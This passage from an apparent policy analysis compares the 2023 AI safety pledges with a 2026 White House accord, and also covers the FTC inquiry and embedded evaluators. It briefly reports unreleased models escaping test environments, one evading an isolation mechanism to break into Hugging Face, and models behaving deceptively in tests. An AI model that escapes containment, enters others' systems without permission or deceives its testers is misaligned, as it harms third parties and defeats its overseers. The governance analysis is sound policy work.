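Since 2023, the FTC had been examining whether ChatGPT broke consumer protection law, according to Claims Journal (2025). In the summer of 2026 it opened a wider investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. This became public at the end of September, when *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) connected it with previously undisclosed security incidents. The agency sent both companies civil subpoenas on 14 October, which a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

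Each of the FTC's demands runs to more than 50 pages, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). They cover documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. The agency also planned to use its legal powers to question senior executives, and to send demands to other AI organisations. Axios reported later in October that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

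The request for marketing materials is the part most relevant to the pledges. To show deception, the FTC needs to compare what a company told the public with what it did, and the documents on incidents and safeguards could show what it did. But the public accounts of the inquiry don't mention the 2023 pledges, and the incidents that prompted it involved unreleased models breaking into websites or behaving deceptively in tests. Some of that conduct may fall outside the red-teaming pledge, which covers public releases.

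The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law. But Curi reported that, on the day the subpoenas went out, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, accusing it of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The case could show whether a court will treat an AI company's general assurances about safety as factual claims it must be able to support.

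## The September 2026 White House accord beside the 2023 pledges

On 29 September 2026, while the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, both companies signed a new set of voluntary promises at the White House. President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the document, a single page of text plus signatures. It is titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here refers broadly to AI. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".

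The 2023 pledges mostly covered what a company would do around the release of a new model, while the accord covers how a company supervises its models from training onwards and who checks that the supervision works.

### How Zuckerberg came to draft it

In August the administration was considering a national AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body that oversees American stockbrokers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta raised objections when Trump phoned him, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which relied on a Business Insider report. He argued that the regulator's members should share the president's light-touch approach, but didn't ask Trump to drop the idea. The plan was not very threatening to begin with, because industry would run the body under either model then being considered (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's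 two AI regulator options are both industry-run*).

Meanwhile, AI companies were disclosing security failures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The best known was an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was also publicly calling for the industry to slow down.

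The idea for the accord came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) broke the story in Semafor, and *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) added details in Politico. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent a draft to other executives before their lunch with Trump the week after the dinner. Huang helped gather support, and two of Politico's five sources said that he and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

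It is still unclear who drafted the 2023 pledges. The first draft of the 2026 accord came from the head of a company that would have to follow its rules, about a month after he objected to a regulator. He may have hoped that a voluntary accord would make the regulator unnecessary. The timing is consistent with that motive, but the accounts of the drafting don't establish it.

### The four steps

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI, gives the terms in most detail. Each company promised to:

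1. Run "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
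3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. Have an independent committee of its board oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The Hugging Face incident shows why a company might need more than the first step. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that OpenAI had a mechanism for isolating the model from the web, but the model got around it. An internal team or outside auditor assigned to attack the mechanism might have found the flaw before the model did.

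News on the day of the lunch also gave a reason for the fourth step. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). If safety staff report to a board committee, directors can hear a warning that executives have dismissed, although the directors could dismiss it too.

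Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, "almost like a constitution". The White House announced no means of enforcing it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump reasoned that the models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into" them. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse but, Duball notes, did not mention the FTC.

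### The December deadlines

The accord contained no dates. Trump had told reporters that a committee of about ten people would oversee the enterprise, and in early October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force soon told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

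On 3 December the Force met the six signatories and the White House published a timetable, which Stan sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

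Unlike the 2023 pledges, the accord sets deadlines, but they are easier to meet than they look. A company has to hire its auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. The board review deadline is even less strict, because the companies are only committed to "aim to" hold the review by the end of January, according to the White House statement that The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes from a Reuters report.

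Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the "critical areas" the controls must monitor are still undefined and that the Force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. If he is right about the Forum, an industry association has become the companies' channel to the government.

### Who signed this time

Only five of the sixteen companies that had made the earlier pledges signed the accord. Four of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had signed in July 2023, and the fifth, Nvidia, in September 2023. Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were the only executives to represent their companies at both the 2023 ceremony and the 2026 signing.

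The addition of xAI, which never signed the 2023 pledges, is a clear gain. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which the White House named as the participant in the December meeting. The independent board committee will presumably consist of SpaceX directors, who also oversee the company's rocket and satellite businesses.

Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the July 2023 pledges, did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch. Microsoft at least still seems willing to make voluntary promises. It had agreed in May to let the government test its models, and it later signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, Google, Nvidia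 and OpenAI among the other signatories.

### How the terms compare

| | 2023 pledges | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| When the checks apply | Red-teaming for major public releases | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Risks named | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; tool use; self-replication; societal harms | Cybersecurity; biosecurity; chemical threats; models entering systems in unintended ways |
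| Work by outsiders | Independent experts help red-team the model | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Publication | A report on each significant new model | Not part of the four steps |
| Dates | None | None at signing; two deadlines added in December |
| Oversight | None specified | A board committee in each company, and later a federal task force |
| Penalties | None | None |
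| If a law follows | Pledges last until regulations cover substantially the same issues | Companies say they are committed whether or not a law requires it |

The accord improves on the 2023 pledges most by covering training, which closes the gap they left for models that a company never releases. That gap mattered a great deal by 2026 because several of the incidents involved models that broke out of test environments. A company that looks for dangerous behaviour only just before release may find it too late.

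The accord's outside work differs from that in the 2023 pledges, and it isn't clear that it is stronger. Suppose a company uses a filter to block questions about nerve agents. An outside expert in chemical weapons, of the sort the 2023 pledges called for, would try to get useful answers out of the model. An auditor could do the same, or could read the company's procedures, inspect some logs and conclude that the filter is operating as intended. Either would seem to satisfy the accord's third step, which allows for "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The White House's December statement makes the auditor's role less clear still, because it describes the job as monitoring "model safety", which sounds broader than checking controls.

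The accord's list of risks leaves out radiological weapons, self-replication and societal harms such as bias, all of which the 2023 pledges covered. The list only gives examples, so a company could still monitor for them. The four steps also don't mention bug bounties, watermarks or protecting model weights. But the accord isn't a regulation, so it doesn't trigger the expiry clause in the 2023 pledges or release companies from their earlier promises on those subjects.

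The accord gives government testers no role either. Their role comes from Trump's June order, which contains what PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls a "voluntary prerelease review framework".

### Precision, targeting and public checks

Wang and colleagues asked three things of future commitments, and the accord does best on precision. On 1 January 2027 a company will either have hired an outside auditor or not, whereas people might argue over whether it had paid "significant attention" to a risk. The promise is also specific enough that a company would take a serious legal risk by falsely claiming to have kept it.

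But the first step is as vague as most of the 2023 text. "Robust" is undefined, and the December promise of "minimum internal standards" seems to let each company write the standard that its auditor will apply. An auditor could then truthfully confirm that a company meets a very low standard. The signatories did agree to meet regularly and develop common standards, which would help. Deutscher points to a possible starting point, a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from several prominent AI companies.

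The accord avoids the targeting problem that Palantir posed in 2023, since none of its signatories mainly builds products on other companies' models. Nvidia is still an awkward fit. It makes models, but it influences AI mainly through its chips, which controls on its models don't address. The larger weakness is that Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer are absent.

The public will be able to check very little. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four steps requires a company to publish the auditor's findings. The companies agreed to announce only one of the tasks in the December timetable, the roadmap for technical controls. If Wang and colleagues scored the accord in February 2027 by their old rule, a company that had kept all its promises could get almost no points. The 2023 text was better in this respect because it promised model reports.

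### What supporters and critics made of it

Some of the criticism resembled that of 2023. Associated Press reporters Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) observed in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. Deutscher made the same point. The objection is fair for the first step, since leading developers already had internal controls. It is weaker for the others, because having a control is different from having someone independent confirm that it works.

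Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the AP that the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

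Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the hacking incidents, and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, went further, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. The accord does little about that. An auditor can tell a company that its controls are weak, but the company still gains by releasing first and bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong.

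Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord "a start", but Amodei added that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Congress seems unlikely to legislate soon, since Trump opposes a federal law and Johnson told reporters that consensus was "elusive". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord's line about possible future laws therefore carries less weight than similar language did in 2023, when the president was asking for such laws.

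### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The most substantial outside testing of late 2026 goes further than either set of White House promises requires. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

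OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining models) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' inner workings). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

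This is much more access than Stein-Perlman found in May 2024, when METR seemed to have no special access to new models. An evaluator who works inside a company can examine models before release and see how staff respond to a bad result, which is much more than a visiting expert can do with a few days' access to a nearly finished model. The right to publish also allows some of the public checking that the accord lacks.

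These organisations might serve as the external auditors that Anthropic and OpenAI must hire by the end of December, since the accord allows for an "evaluator". But an evaluator that looks for dangerous abilities does a different job from an auditor that checks every control against a standard, and a company may need both.

The arrangements, like the accord, are voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI chose whom to admit and on what terms, and the accord does not oblige Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI to offer similar access. METR is now working inside two of the leading developers and would need many more people to do the same at all six. OpenAI's right to ask for delays could matter most just before a launch. If METR found a serious problem the week before a release, OpenAI could ask it to hold the report until the public was already using the model.
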